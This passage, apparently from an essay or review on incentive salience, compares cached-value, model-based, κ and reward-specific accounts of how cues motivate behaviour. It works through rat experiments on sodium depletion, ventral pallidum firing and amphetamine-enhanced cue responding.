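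Millidge and colleagues also describe how dopamine might weight stored values by need. In a simulated network, slow changes in dopamine neurons' activity signal current need, while brief bursts signal prediction errors. The slow activity controls how strongly neurons in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, express their stored values. The network, which had 10 dopamine neurons, 50 striatal neurons and partly random connections, learned to value juice when only juice was needed and banana when only banana was needed. A drug that raised the slow signal could therefore increase a cue's pull without new learning, as Robinson and Berridge propose.

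The main conflict is with Dayan and Berridge's claim that instant revaluation requires a model.

Need-weighted values still leave out part of incentive salience. Like the κ model, they don't explain why the rat nibbles the lever, and they can't easily explain 'wanting' for something that only causes pain. In Reward Bases, such an object could become attractive only if pain gained a positive weight, and no bodily need would give it one.

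## Where the four views predict different results

Suppose a rat with normal sodium learns that one lever predicts a squirt of disgustingly salty water, worth −1, and that another predicts sugar, worth 1. Each lever and its taste count as one moment here, so the levers' stored values are also −1 and 1. The experimenter then makes the rat short of sodium for the first time and presents the salt lever without any salt. If the rat tasted salt now, the taste would be worth 1.

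With a single cached value, the lever is still worth −1. The first time it appears and nothing follows, the prediction error is $0 - (-1) = 1$, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the value rises to −0.5. Repeating this raises it to −0.25 and then closer to 0. The rat could therefore stop avoiding the lever during the test, but it would have no reason to run to it. The value could become positive only if the rat tasted salt again. Starting from −1, it would reach 0 after one taste and 0.5 after two.

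The other three accounts can all give a value of 1 the first time the lever appears:

- In the additive κ model, a κ of about 7.4 adds 2 to the stored −1.
- On the model-based account, the lever brings salt to mind, and the brain gives salt its new worth of 1.
- With reward-specific values, the lever has a stored salt value of 1, and the weight on it changes from −1 to 1.

All three also leave the sugar lever at 1, because a need for sodium changes nothing about sugar. They agree only because the example uses matching values of κ, worth and weight, but a researcher who fits these numbers to a rat's behaviour can always make them match. The claim that the brain computes 'wanting' afresh therefore requires instant revaluation, but instant revaluation is not enough to show that 'wanting' is a separate process.

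An experiment must meet strict conditions even to rule out a single cached value. Zhang and colleagues required the response to the salt cue to rise selectively the first time the cue appeared in the new state, before the rat had tasted salt again. The need must also be new, because old learning can generalise. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. Thirsty rats that had never drunk sugar water while thirsty still favoured a lever for dilute sugar water, but not one for concentrated sugar water. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that the dilute solution tasted like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty.

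### Tests that can separate the views

The table shows what each view predicts at the first encounter, before any new learning. An immediate change would count against any view whose entry is "no change".

| Test | Single cached value | Incentive salience (κ) | Model-based value | Reward-specific values | Run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New need for sodium | No change | Salt lever can attract | Salt lever can attract | Salt lever can attract | Yes |
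| New worth for a reward with no stored value of its own | No change | Can change, but no rule says when | Changes | No change | Related tests |
| Change in which outcome follows, learned without the cue | No change | Depends on the version | Changes | No change | Related tests |
| Early and late cues, with κ or the reward's worth raised | No selective gain | Late cue gains far more | Both gain in proportion | Both gain in proportion | Yes, with amphetamine |
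| Cue removed, need persists | Pull ends | Pull ends | Pull may continue | Pull ends | Yes |
| Dopamine activity raised, outcome unchanged | Cues of equal value gain equally | Pull rises and stays raised | No lasting rise | Pull rises if dopamine sets the weights | Yes |
| Outcome predicted to be bad | No pursuit | Pursuit possible | No pursuit | No pursuit | Yes, with brain stimulation |

The table omits nibbling a useless lever because this behavior doesn't clearly separate the views. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* suggests that learned values could explain how much rats nibble and sniff the lever or the food tray.

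### A reward with no stored value of its own

The brain can reweight only the kinds of reward it tracks separately, so one test would use a need outside that set, but such a need is hard to find. If a need matters enough for the brain to have an innate way of valuing what meets it, the brain may well store a separate value for that kind of reward too. If the brain has no such innate way, a model-based system can't give the reward a new value either.

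An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing the food's value while the cue is absent. Suppose one lever predicts vanilla pellets and another predicts equally nourishing banana pellets. In a different cage, the experimenter makes the rat ill after it eats vanilla pellets, until it refuses them. The experimenter then presents both levers without food. On the model-based account, only the vanilla lever should stop attracting the rat. If the rat stores one value for food, both levers should keep attracting it or both should stop. The κ model allows a selective loss, since Zhang and colleagues apply the additive form to taste aversions, but it doesn't specify how κ would change for vanilla alone.

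A defender of reward-specific values could reply that the rat began to store a separate value for vanilla during training. To rule out this reply, the theory's defenders have to list the stored values in advance. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the list may include protein, carbohydrate, water, salt, sex, social rewards and the cost of effort. They also suggest that the brain may learn new kinds, and call for studies of whether dopamine neurons can come to represent them. If the list grows to include every outcome the animal can distinguish, the theory needs more than a few stored values and becomes much like the successor representation.

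### A change in what follows the cue

In another test, a lever comes before a light, and the light comes with sugar worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the light is worth 1 and the lever 0.9. The experimenter removes the lever and shows the light without sugar until the light's value falls to 0. When the lever returns, a rat that plans should value it at 0, because the lever leads to the light, which no longer leads to sugar. A rat that relies on a cached value for the lever, a stored sugar value or a successor representation should still value the lever at 0.9.

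The κ model's equation and its simulations lead to different predictions. The equation adds the light's present stored value to the lever's immediate reward, so the lever's incentive salience should fall to 0. In the simulations, κ acts on the lever's own stored value, which is still 0.9. The model's defenders would have to choose between these versions before the experiment.

This test separates model-based values from reward-specific ones better than the salt test does, because it doesn't depend on how the brain values an unfamiliar need. The experimenter should check that the rat has learned about the light, for example by seeing whether it still goes to the food tray when the light comes on. Otherwise, if the lever still attracts the rat, that might only mean the rat hadn't noticed the change.

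### Early and late cues

When sugar follows an early tone and a late tone, a drug or need that triples κ raises only the late tone's value, whereas tripling the sugar's worth in a planner raises the value of both tones. The ratio of the late tone's value to the early tone's therefore grows from 1.1 to 3.3 in the κ model but stays at 1.1 in a planner. The increase in this ratio is the evidence for κ, because the late tone's greater pull alone could also come from a cached value, which is higher for the later tone.

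Reward-specific values also keep the ratio at 1.1 if each kind of reward has the same discount factor. If the stored sugar value has a steeper factor of 0.3, the ratio is 3.3 before and after. A brain that adds a general value to a steeply discounted sugar value could also produce a growing ratio. For example, general values of 0.9 and 1 plus sugar values of 0.3 and 1 give 1.2 and 2. Tripling only the sugar part gives 1.8 and 4, so the ratio rises from 1.7 to 2.2. A model that looks only one step ahead could favour the late tone too. This test therefore provides good evidence against a full planner with a long horizon but weak evidence for κ in particular.

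Zhang and colleagues also used the sequence to interpret recordings from neurons. They expected neurons that signal prediction error to respond most to the early tone, those that signal value to the sugar, and those that signal 'wanting' to the late tone. They acknowledge that the conclusion depends on assuming that prediction peaks at the early tone and 'wanting' at the late one.

Byrnes's account suggests a related test with one cue. If the brain's prediction of a salty taste fades steeply with delay, even a short gap between the lever's withdrawal and the salt should greatly weaken revaluation. The same gap should weaken revaluation much less in a planner with an ordinary discount factor.

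### Removing the cue

If effort fades after the cue is removed, even though the need persists, this counts against a planner with a steady goal. It doesn't favour 'wanting' over a cached value for the cue or a reward-specific value, because those also have no effect once the cue is gone.

### Raised dopamine activity

An increase in a cue's pull as soon as dopamine activity rises doesn't always rule out cached value. In the model of McClure and colleagues, the parameter $m$ sets how strongly a prediction error affects the choice of action. If a drug raised $m$ from 2 to 6, the probability of a step towards a lever with an error of 0.9 would rise from 0.86 to almost 1, while the probability of a step with an error of 0 would stay at 0.5. The drug would immediately strengthen pursuit of a valued cue, without new learning and without making the rat more active when no cue was present.

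McClure and colleagues described incentive salience in similar terms, though they didn't model drugs this way. In their account, blocking dopamine receptors leaves assigned values intact but hinders their use in choosing actions. A critic who explains a drug's effect through $m$ keeps the cached value but grants much of what Robinson and Berridge claim, which is that something besides that value determines the cue's pull.

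To rule out this version of the cached account, an experimenter needs two cues with equal stored values and a reason to expect only one to become more attractive. Combining a drug with hunger or thirst could provide that reason. If thirst and amphetamine together increased the attraction of a water lever more than that of an equally valued food lever, an increase in $m$ couldn't explain the difference. Reward-specific values could explain it if dopamine expresses the weights, so this experiment wouldn't separate them from incentive salience.

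### A bad outcome

The clearest evidence that 'wanting' is separate from prediction would be an animal pursuing an outcome it predicts will be bad. Salt experiments can't provide this evidence, because a rat short of sodium 'likes' salt. The outcome has to stay bad throughout, and the experimenter has to measure what the animal expects separately from its pursuit of the cue. For example, a second lever could let the rat cancel the outcome. If the rat nibbled the cue and also pressed that lever, it would be drawn to a cue for something it was trying to avoid.

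The timing of any brain stimulation also matters. Suppose an object delivers pain worth −1 and stimulation adds 2 to the learning signal at each encounter. In McClure and colleagues' equation, the stored value approaches $-1 + 2 = 1$, so the rat would pursue the object because of what it had learned. If the experimenter stimulates the brain only after ordinary training, the stored value is still negative when the rat next meets the object. If the rat were immediately attracted to the object, that would be much harder to explain by any kind of predicted value.

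### Fixing κ before the test

For any stored value $v$ and any pull $p$ that an experimenter measures later, the additive model fits perfectly if

$$\kappa = e^{\,p - v}$$

If the salt lever's value rises from −1 to 1, κ is 7.4. If it rises only to −0.5, κ is 1.6, and if it falls to −2, κ is 0.37. No result can refute the model if the researcher chooses κ after seeing the data. Researchers can adjust the value of salt in a model-based account, or the weight in a reward-specific one, just as freely. Smith and Read also chose their numbers to meet a list of objectives, one of which was that a strong salt solution should become attractive when the need for salt is great enough.

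A researcher could fix κ by measuring salt intake. The researcher depletes one group of rats of sodium to different degrees and lets them drink salt water. These rats never see the levers. The amount each rat drinks in the first minute, compared with intake of sugar solutions of known appeal, measures how much salt is worth at each level of need. A second group learns about the levers while its sodium is normal and doesn't taste salt again before the test. Intake and approach have different units, so the researcher uses one level of need to set the conversion between them, and can then predict approach at every other level without fitting it to the data.

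Adding a lever for weaker salt makes the test stricter. Suppose the strong salt lever has a stored value of −1 and the weak one −0.5. Suppose also that the additive term, estimated from intake of strong salt, is 0, 1 and 2 at three levels of need.

| Additive term, log κ | Strong lever, additive κ | Weak lever, additive κ | Strong lever, one salt value | Weak lever, one salt value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
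| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The κ model and a single weighted salt value fit the strong lever equally well but predict different results for the weak one. With additive κ, the weak lever always leads by 0.5. With one salt value, its lead disappears and then reverses. In Smith and Read's version, the weaker solution's lead shrinks more gradually as need rises. A model-based value should follow the worth of each solution, which the researcher can also measure by intake.

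Researchers can also estimate κ from one of the three incentive properties that Meyer and colleagues list and use it to predict the other two. If κ is 3 when estimated from approach, the same value should predict how hard the rat works to make the cue appear and how much the cue raises effort on another task. If each measure needs a different κ, then κ doesn't describe a single process.

Sharing κ between conditions can expose a model's failure even when a researcher picks its value by hand. van Swieten and Bogacz compared the additive model with the dopamine responses to salt cues that Cone and colleagues recorded. They set κ at 3 when need rose between training and testing, and at 1/3 when it fell. The model could account for the responses of rats that had learned the cue while short of sodium. For rats trained with normal sodium, it predicted a cue value $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ higher when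 they were tested depleted, whatever stored value was assumed. The recordings showed no such difference. Someone defending the model could deny that dopamine bursts measure the cue's incentive salience, but would then have to name another measure in advance.

### Results that would refute each view

Incentive salience would not be a separate process if a cue's attraction always matched how good the animal expected the outcome to be. A drug that raises dopamine activity would then change the attraction only when it also changed the outcome's predicted value, and the effect would disappear after the animal repeatedly experienced the outcome under the drug. No cue would attract an animal that, by an independent measure, expected something bad. κ might still describe how hunger or sodium need changes a cue's value, but only as shorthand for a model-based or need-weighted value. The narrower claim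 that the brain recomputes 'wanting' at each encounter with a cue would be false if selective changes in 'wanting' always required the animal to taste the outcome again first.

If a cue's pull changed selectively the first time the animal saw it in a bodily state the animal had never experienced, that would refute the view that a single cached value accounts for all of the cue's pull. The brain could still store such a value and use it elsewhere.

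The model-based account would fail to explain instant revaluation if a new need changed a cue's pull at once but a change in what follows the cue did not, even in animals that had clearly learned about that change. It would be incomplete as an account of the pull if a drug still affected the pull after the animals had repeatedly tasted an unchanged outcome. A failure to revalue is weaker evidence against the account, because Dayan and Berridge discuss the possibility that a model already contains the new worth but is so uncertain about it that a cached value controls behaviour until the animal tastes the outcome. They propose interfering with the prefrontal cortex's input to dopamine neurons to see whether instant revaluation still occurs. If it did, that input would be unnecessary, but a simpler model elsewhere in the brain could still be responsible.

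The view that a few reward-specific values are enough would fail if animals immediately revalued a cue for a single flavour that wasn't on the list of rewards set in advance, or adjusted at once when a link between events changed. Neither result would rule out such values, because an animal could store them and also plan.

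## Does a cue change its pull at first sight in a bodily state never felt before?

Hunger is a poor test because every rat has felt it. Dayan and Berridge point out that rats have also eaten while nearly full, at the end of long meals, so they may have learned what food is worth in that state too. Sodium shortage is a better test because laboratory rats almost never experience it and an experimenter can produce it overnight.

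The usual method is to inject two drugs. Furosemide makes the kidneys excrete sodium, and deoxycorticosterone imitates aldosterone, a hormone the body releases when sodium is low. Stouffer (2006), in *The Neurobiology of Latent Learning in the Rat using Salt Appetite*, explains that aldosterone works together with another hormone, angiotensin II. Doses of each that have no effect alone produce a strong appetite for salt when combined. By the day after the injections, rats eagerly drink salt solutions that they would normally drink little of.

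### Bars, flavours and places

In 1968 Krieckhaus and Wolf trained some rats to press a bar for salt solution and others to press it for water. They then stopped delivering either liquid. When the rats were short of sodium, those that had earned salt kept pressing longer than those that had earned water.

In 1971, Khavari and Eisman added a sugar solution, which rats like, to test whether salt had simply been the better reward all along. According to Stouffer, sugar made pressing no more persistent than salt or water did when the rats lacked none of the three. Rats pressed more persistently only when they lacked the particular thing they had earned.

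Steven Byrnes describes a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. It suggests that these results bear on cues, even though pressing a bar is an action. In simplified form, the cage had one door leading to salt water and another leading to plain water. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door, and the water door sometimes opened by itself. For the others, the doors were swapped. The experimenters then made the rats short of sodium, sealed both doors and disconnected the lever.

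The two groups pressed equally often, although only one had earned salt by pressing. But how much the rats pressed depended on the sodium shortage and on how often they had encountered salt in that cage. The need for sodium therefore seems to have acted through the cage, which had become a cue for salt and increased pressing in general.

Other experiments used flavours as cues. Fudim (1978) paired flavours such as almond or banana with salt, and Rescorla and Freberg published a similar experiment the same year. According to Zhang and colleagues, when the rats later ran short of sodium, they sought out and drank the flavour that had been paired with salt, even though it no longer contained any.

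A place can also act as the cue. Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, let rats drink salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days. The rats then chose between the compartments, with nothing to drink in either. Rats with normal sodium preferred the water compartment, and rats short of sodium preferred the salt compartment. When the experimenters swapped the two groups' bodily states, their preferences swapped too.

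A single cached value for each compartment can't explain this. If the water compartment had the higher value after training, the rats should have kept preferring it until they drank salt again. The rats that had favoured the salt compartment later went back to favouring the water compartment once their sodium was normal, so the original learning seems to have survived the change in need.

Rats can learn about salt very quickly when they don't need it. Surgical damage to the part of the thalamus that relays taste normally prevents rats from drinking more salt when they are short of sodium. In experiments Stouffer describes, rats that had drunk salt in a particular place before the surgery did drink more when they later ran short, but only if the salt was still in that place. Thirty seconds of drinking before surgery was enough. This fits poorly with the model of van Swieten and Bogacz, in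 which simulated rats learn about salt 100 times more slowly when their sodium is nearly normal.

### Neurons in the ventral pallidum

Four of the five researchers who developed the κ model also recorded how neurons in the ventral pallidum respond to a salt cue (Tindell and colleagues, 2009). The ventral pallidum receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens, and the researchers expected a signal for 'wanting' to pass through it.

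As Zhang and colleagues describe it, rats with normal sodium levels learned that one tone predicted a squirt of salt water three times as salty as the sea and another cue predicted sugar. A third cue predicted nothing. During training, only the sugar cue produced strong firing. The experimenters then injected the two drugs and presented the cues again the next day without salt or sugar. The salt tone now produced firing at least as strong as the sugar cue did. Firing to the sugar cue and the third cue did not increase.

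Dayan and Berridge report that the strong response occurred only when a rat both needed sodium and heard the salt tone, as the Bindra-Toates rule predicts. They add that the tone had no location the rats could approach, so the firing wasn't a by-product of approach.

It is less clear what the firing means. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, because a neuron can't fire less than zero times a second, a change from weak to strong firing might mean that the tone went from repellent to attractive or only from neutral to attractive. The same region also responds to pleasure. Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Ventral Pallidum Firing Codes Hedonic Reward*, had used the change in the taste of salt during sodium shortage to argue that firing there tracks 'liking'. The response to the salt tone could therefore signal expected pleasure.

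### A repellent lever becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, saw two gaps in the earlier work. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Robinson who developed the addiction theory with Berridge.) A rat short of sodium might approach a salt cue only because the cue signals a way to relieve distress, without finding the cue itself attractive. The earlier work also left unclear whether a new need could overcome an intense learned dislike.

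They trained twelve female rats with three levers, each of which slid out of the wall with its own sound:

- The salt lever came before a squirt of 9 per cent salt solution, which went straight into the mouth through an implanted tube. Rats with normal sodium gape in disgust at this solution.
- The sugar lever came out of the opposite wall and predicted a squirt of 17 per cent sugar solution.
- The control lever predicted nothing.

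After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. One night the experimenters injected the two drugs, and the next day they showed the rats the levers without salt or sugar.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared (p = 0.038, so chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 4 of 100 such experiments). Within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it (p = 0.008). They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although it wasn't salty and pressing it had never brought salt. One rat went to the slot before the lever had come out. Approach to the sugar lever did not increase (p = 0.49), and the rats still ignored the control lever.

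Later the same day, the experimenters again followed the salt lever with salt. The rats now 'liked' the salt, but tasting it again did not make them approach the lever more than they had before. That night they drank about 21 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with less than 3 ml normally.

Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, the rats saw the lever again without salt and were much less attracted to it. If they had relied on a cached value, the 'liked' squirts should have raised it, and it should have stayed high. This result is harder to interpret than the first, because the rats had free access to the weaker salt solution while they recovered and could have learned from it that salt was no longer pleasant. Robinson and Berridge also describe the return to repulsion as partial, which would make sense if the rats had learned something from the squirts they 'liked'.

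#### Other explanations of the approach

General excitement can't explain the result, because a drug that made rats respond more vigorously to everything should have made them flee the salt lever faster. Their unchanged response to the sugar lever is weaker evidence against general excitement than it looks, since they were already approaching that lever eagerly and could hardly have approached it more.

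Another possibility is that the rats felt so different after the injections that they forgot what the salt lever predicted and treated it like the sugar lever. Robinson and Berridge allow that experience with the sugar lever may have helped make the salt lever attractive. But the control lever was also metal, and the rats went on ignoring it. A fourth lever that predicted a bitter taste would have been useful, because if sodium shortage had made that lever attractive too, the change would have had nothing to do with salt.

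Byrnes thinks the rats may have learned earlier that salt is good when sodium is low. Even if they had, they had never seen the lever in that state. To apply what they had learned to the lever, they would have to know that it predicted salt, and a single cached value doesn't contain that information. Byrnes's doubt therefore weakens the claim that the brain can value salt without any relevant experience, but the cached account still doesn't explain the result.

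The experiment was small and came from the laboratory of the theory's main defender, but the effect was large and essentially every rat showed it. The experiments with bars, flavours and places, several of them from other laboratories, also support instant revaluation. They offer less support for the more dramatic reversal, in which rats that had backed away from an object began to gnaw it.

The reversal was equally strong in sign-trackers and goal-trackers, whom the experimenters had identified beforehand in the standard task with a food tray. Here the salt and sugar arrived directly in the mouth, so there was no tray to approach instead of the lever. The equal reversal therefore might not mean that goal-trackers can find a cue as attractive as sign-trackers do.

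#### 'Liking' changed as well

More than 80 per cent of the rats made 'liking' reactions, such as licking their paws, to the salt lever before they had tasted any salt that day. When the salt arrived, it produced about six times as many of these reactions as the lever alone, and less than half the usual disgust.

'Wanting', 'liking' and the value of the outcome therefore all changed together. A rat that expected the salt to taste good would have behaved the same way. Zhang and colleagues concede that sodium appetite increases both 'wanting' and 'liking', and say the ventral pallidum experiment was meant to show that a cue's effect can change before the animal tastes the outcome again.

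The rats approached the lever at once, and their 'liking' reactions came near the end of each presentation. This timing does not favour a separate process. During training the salt had always arrived as the lever withdrew, so any account that includes expectation would predict 'liking' reactions at that moment.

These results show that a single cached value cannot fully explain a cue's pull. The other three accounts can all explain the reversal. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats must have used a memory of the salty taste, since the only value they could remember for it was a bad one. But a separately stored salt value would explain the reversal equally well.

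#### Brain activity during the reversal

In another 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after being strongly active. Three of the four groups were short of sodium. One of these saw the salt lever, another saw no lever, and the third tasted a weaker salt solution. The fourth group had normal sodium and provided the baseline.

The lever and the need together raised Fos by 1,700 per cent in the front half of the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens, by more than 600 per cent in the front half of the ventral pallidum, and by more than 450 per cent in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons. The need alone had a smaller effect in fewer regions. It raised Fos by more than 500 per cent in the core of the nucleus accumbens but, according to Dayan and Berridge, did not raise it significantly in the ventral tegmental area.

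The paper lists no group that saw the salt lever while their sodium levels were normal, so these figures can't show the lever's effect without sodium need. The ventral pallidum recordings provide this comparison for one brain region, since the salt tone produced little firing there until the rats needed sodium.

Fos also accumulates over many minutes. During that time the rats that saw the lever were probably running to it and gnawing it, so the approach may have caused some of the activity. Fos in the ventral tegmental area does not show that the lever triggered a burst of dopamine either, and Cone and colleagues found no such burst when they tested a salt cue after a similar change in sodium.

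### Rats without a neocortex

Planning in mammals is thought to depend partly on the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain. If instant revaluation required elaborate planning, removing the neocortex should abolish it. Wirsig and Grill tested this in 1982 by giving the bar-pressing task to rats that had lost most of their neocortex.

Stouffer reports that removing the neocortex did not disrupt the effect, whether the surgery came before or after training. The rats therefore seem not to have needed the neocortex to learn about the salt or to use what they had learned. The appetite itself also survives such surgery. Wolf, Dicara and Braun (1970), in *Sodium appetite in rats after neocortical ablation*, had found that rats without a neocortex still drank more salt solution when short of sodium.

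Dayan and Berridge conclude that this kind of revaluation doesn't require the cortex, including the orbitofrontal cortex, which is often linked to model-based value. They list the orbitofrontal cortex among the regions where Fos rose in the lever experiment, but that rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). They then ask whether a model deeper in the brain could link several events or only predict the one that immediately follows a cue, and whether it could work for many outcomes or only for a few basic needs.

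The finding best fits the simpler proposals, such as Pavlov's stimulus substitution, a separately stored salt value, and Byrnes's innate circuits that respond to a predicted taste. But it doesn't show that intact rats rely on such a simple process, because a healthy brain may have several ways of reaching the same result.

According to Stouffer, the surgery also spared cortex towards the back of the brain, including the entorhinal and perirhinal areas, which connect the neocortex to the hippocampus. Stouffer's own experiments showed that the entorhinal cortex matters when the cue is a place. Rats needed both the entorhinal cortex and the upper part of the hippocampus to learn and remember which compartment had contained salt. To use that memory when they were short of sodium, they also needed the lower part of the hippocampus.

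Wirsig and Grill's rats therefore still had a cortical area that the place version of the task depends on. It is uncertain whether bar-pressing also depends on the hippocampus. After Owen and Butler cut a major bundle of fibres connected to it, sodium-deficient rats pressed no more than rats with enough sodium. But both groups pressed more than usual, so the damage may have made them press indiscriminately without erasing what they knew about salt.

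A rat must combine many features of a place before the place can predict anything, while a lever with its own tone is a simpler cue. How much of the brain revaluation requires may therefore depend more on the cue's complexity than on how the brain works out what salt is worth. The bar-pressing result alone doesn't show that rats without a neocortex would also start to gnaw a lever they had once avoided.

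### Is sodium a special case?

Wild animals often face sodium shortages, which can kill them. Kenyan elephants that have chewed salty rock in a volcanic cave reportedly follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to find more. Animals may well have evolved to recognise salt and value it when they need it, without learning its worth by trial and error. If so, the lever experiment might reveal a specialised mechanism for salt but little about motivation in general.

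Berridge argues that bodily state has similar effects on many other rewards, including warmth for a cold animal and coolness for a hot one. But these examples show only that a need changes how pleasant the outcome itself is, not that it changes a cue's pull before the animal has experienced the outcome in the new state.

Instant revaluation isn't unique to sodium. In the closest parallel, Coldwell and Tordoff showed in 1993 that the bar-pressing experiment also works when rats learn about calcium and later run short of it. But calcium is also an essential mineral, and evolution could have prepared rats for a shortage of it in much the same way.

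Hunger and thirst would be more convincing because they involve a wide range of foods and drinks. Some responses change at once with these needs, as flap-opening did in Balleine's experiment and the dopamine response to a lever did in Papageorgiou and colleagues' recordings. Other responses change only after the rats taste the food or drink again. But all these rats had been hungry, thirsty and full many times before, so even the immediate changes could reflect old learning about what food and drink are worth in each state.

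The evidence is therefore strongest for a need that is unusually easy to induce for the first time and unusually likely to have its own innate mechanism. It shows that the brain can revalue a cue the first time the cue appears in a new bodily state, but not that it can do so for every reward.

In their account of addiction, Robinson and Berridge argue that if a change in brain state can make a cue for something disgusting attractive, it could make cues for drugs, which are already pleasant, more attractive still. However, salt cues may become attractive because the brain has an innate way of estimating salt's value to a body that lacks it, and no such mechanism could have evolved for cocaine. In that case, sensitization would have to increase the pull of drug cues in some other way, such as through a direct effect on dopamine.

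## Does raising dopamine activity strengthen a cue's pull without new learning?

Amphetamine raises dopamine levels in the brain within minutes, without making the animal hungrier or thirstier. An experimenter can therefore train a rat normally, give it the drug, and show it the cue before it has tasted the reward while drugged. If the cue immediately becomes more attractive, the value stored during training can't fully explain its attraction.

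### Amphetamine and a sugar cue

Cindy Wyvell and Kent Berridge tested this in 2000 using Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer. Over two weeks, rats learned that pressing one lever earned sugar pellets and pressing another earned nothing. The experimenters then locked the levers and trained ten of the rats with a light mounted on the sugar lever. The light came on 50 times, for 30 seconds each time, and was always followed by three free pellets. Ten control rats got the same number of lights and pellets, but at unrelated times.

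Before each test, the rats received an injection of saline or of 2, 10 or 20 micrograms of amphetamine per side into the shell of the nucleus accumbens. Each rat had all four injections, two days apart, in varying order. During the half-hour test, the light came on five times, whatever the rat did, and no pellets arrived. Eight rats remained in each group after the experimenters excluded those whose injections had missed the target.

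The light made the trained rats press the sugar lever more, and the effect grew with the dose of amphetamine. Wyvell and Berridge analysed the square roots of the press counts, because higher counts varied more. On this scale, the light added 0.77 after saline, and 1.35, 1.84 and 2.10 after the three doses of amphetamine. They report that the drug increased pressing during the light by up to 400 per cent. When the light went off, pressing dropped back to its undrugged rate. In the control rats, amphetamine did not change the effect of the light.

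A rat attracted to a light on a lever might press the lever by accident while investigating the light. Wyvell and Berridge therefore trained a third group with a sound from a wall speaker, with the levers removed from the cage. In these rats, 5 micrograms of amphetamine per side more than doubled sugar-lever pressing during the sound, compared with saline. The drug had no effect during silence or another sound that had never predicted sugar.

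They also tested 'liking' in 11 other rats, using the original doses and a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine. Amphetamine did not increase 'liking' reactions, which showed a weak downward trend (p = 0.098). So a rat that correctly predicted how sugar would taste under the drug had no reason to value the cue more.

A later study, *Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward*, found that injecting a chemical involved in stress into the same part of the brain increased pressing during a sugar cue but not at other times. Amphetamine produced much the same pattern in the same rats. This supports Robinson and Berridge's claim that stress can amplify a cue's pull, but it also means amplification may not always begin with dopamine.

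#### Could the rats have learned during the test?

The rats tasted no sugar during the tests, but they saw the light five times in each one. Each time nothing followed, its stored value should have fallen through extinction. A drug that boosts the learning signal could slow this fall. Suppose that the light starts at 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and amphetamine adds 0.6 to every prediction error:

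| Appearance of the light | Stored value after saline | Stored value after amphetamine |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Fourth | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Fifth | 0.06 | 0.62 |

Averaged over the test, the drugged rats would press more during the light, even though amphetamine had never raised the light's value above 0.9. Only pressing during the light's first appearance can distinguish this explanation from an immediate increase in pull. Zhang and colleagues report that the increase began with the first presentations, which is good evidence that learning during the test did not cause it.

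### Dopamine as general vigour

Another explanation is that dopamine sets how vigorously an animal does everything. Yael Niv, Nathaniel Daw, Peter Dayan and a colleague developed this idea mathematically in 2007. Acting quickly takes effort, while acting slowly uses up time in which the animal could collect other rewards. If an action lasting $\tau$ seconds costs $C/\tau$ in effort, and the animal earns an average reward of $R$ per second, the total cost is

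$$\frac{C}{\tau} + R\tau$$

This is lowest when

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{C}{R}}$$

With $C = 1$, the best duration is 2 seconds when $R = 0.25$ and 1 second when $R = 1$. Niv and colleagues proposed that the background level of dopamine represents $R$. Amphetamine would then make the animal speed up all its actions, as if rewards had become more plentiful.

General vigour could also explain why the light's effect grows under the drug. Suppose a rat presses twice between lights and six times during an equally long light. If the drug doubles both rates, the light's effect grows from four extra presses to eight. Taking square roots of the press counts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the difference still grows from 1.04 to 1.46.

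Percentages are therefore more informative, and amphetamine increased sugar-lever pressing by a much larger percentage when the light was on than when it was off. The rats trained with a sound provide clearer evidence, because the drug had no detectable effect on their sugar-lever pressing when no sound was playing.

Pressing on the lever that earned nothing does reflect some general restlessness. Between lights, amphetamine increased pressing on this lever by a larger percentage than on the sugar lever, although the number of presses stayed low. During the light, the sugar lever had the larger percentage increase. Anthony Dickinson and colleagues also found in 2000 that drugs that block dopamine receptors suppressed the extra pressing triggered by a food cue but did not affect ordinary pressing, which a general loss of vigour should also have reduced.

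A theorist could propose that vigour varies from moment to moment, and that dopamine increases it most when a cue signals reward. This would fit the results much better, but the theorist would then be accepting that dopamine amplifies the motivating effect of a reward cue, which is a large part of the incentive salience hypothesis.

### What a cached value can still explain

A cached-value account can explain the amphetamine results without assuming a general increase in vigour. In the 2003 model of McClure and colleagues, extra dopamine can strengthen responding directly, but it would have little effect between cues or on a lever that had never produced a reward, because there would be little cached value to amplify.

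The experiment used only one reward, so it can't rule out the possibility that the drug amplified every positive cached value, which would have the same effect.

The 2003 model needs changes before it can explain transfer, though. Its simulated rat takes a step because the step leads somewhere better. In Wyvell and Berridge's training, the pellets followed the light whether or not the rat did anything, so the light gave the rat no new reason to press the lever. The model would need another rule, under which a signal of coming reward makes the rat more likely to perform whatever rewarded action is available.

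Timing is a second difficulty. The prediction error fades soon after the light comes on, so if it drives pressing, the extra presses should be concentrated at the start of the 30 seconds. A theorist could instead let the light's value drive pressing. Amphetamine would then have to amplify the effect of that value:

$$\text{pull} = \kappa \times V(\text{light})$$

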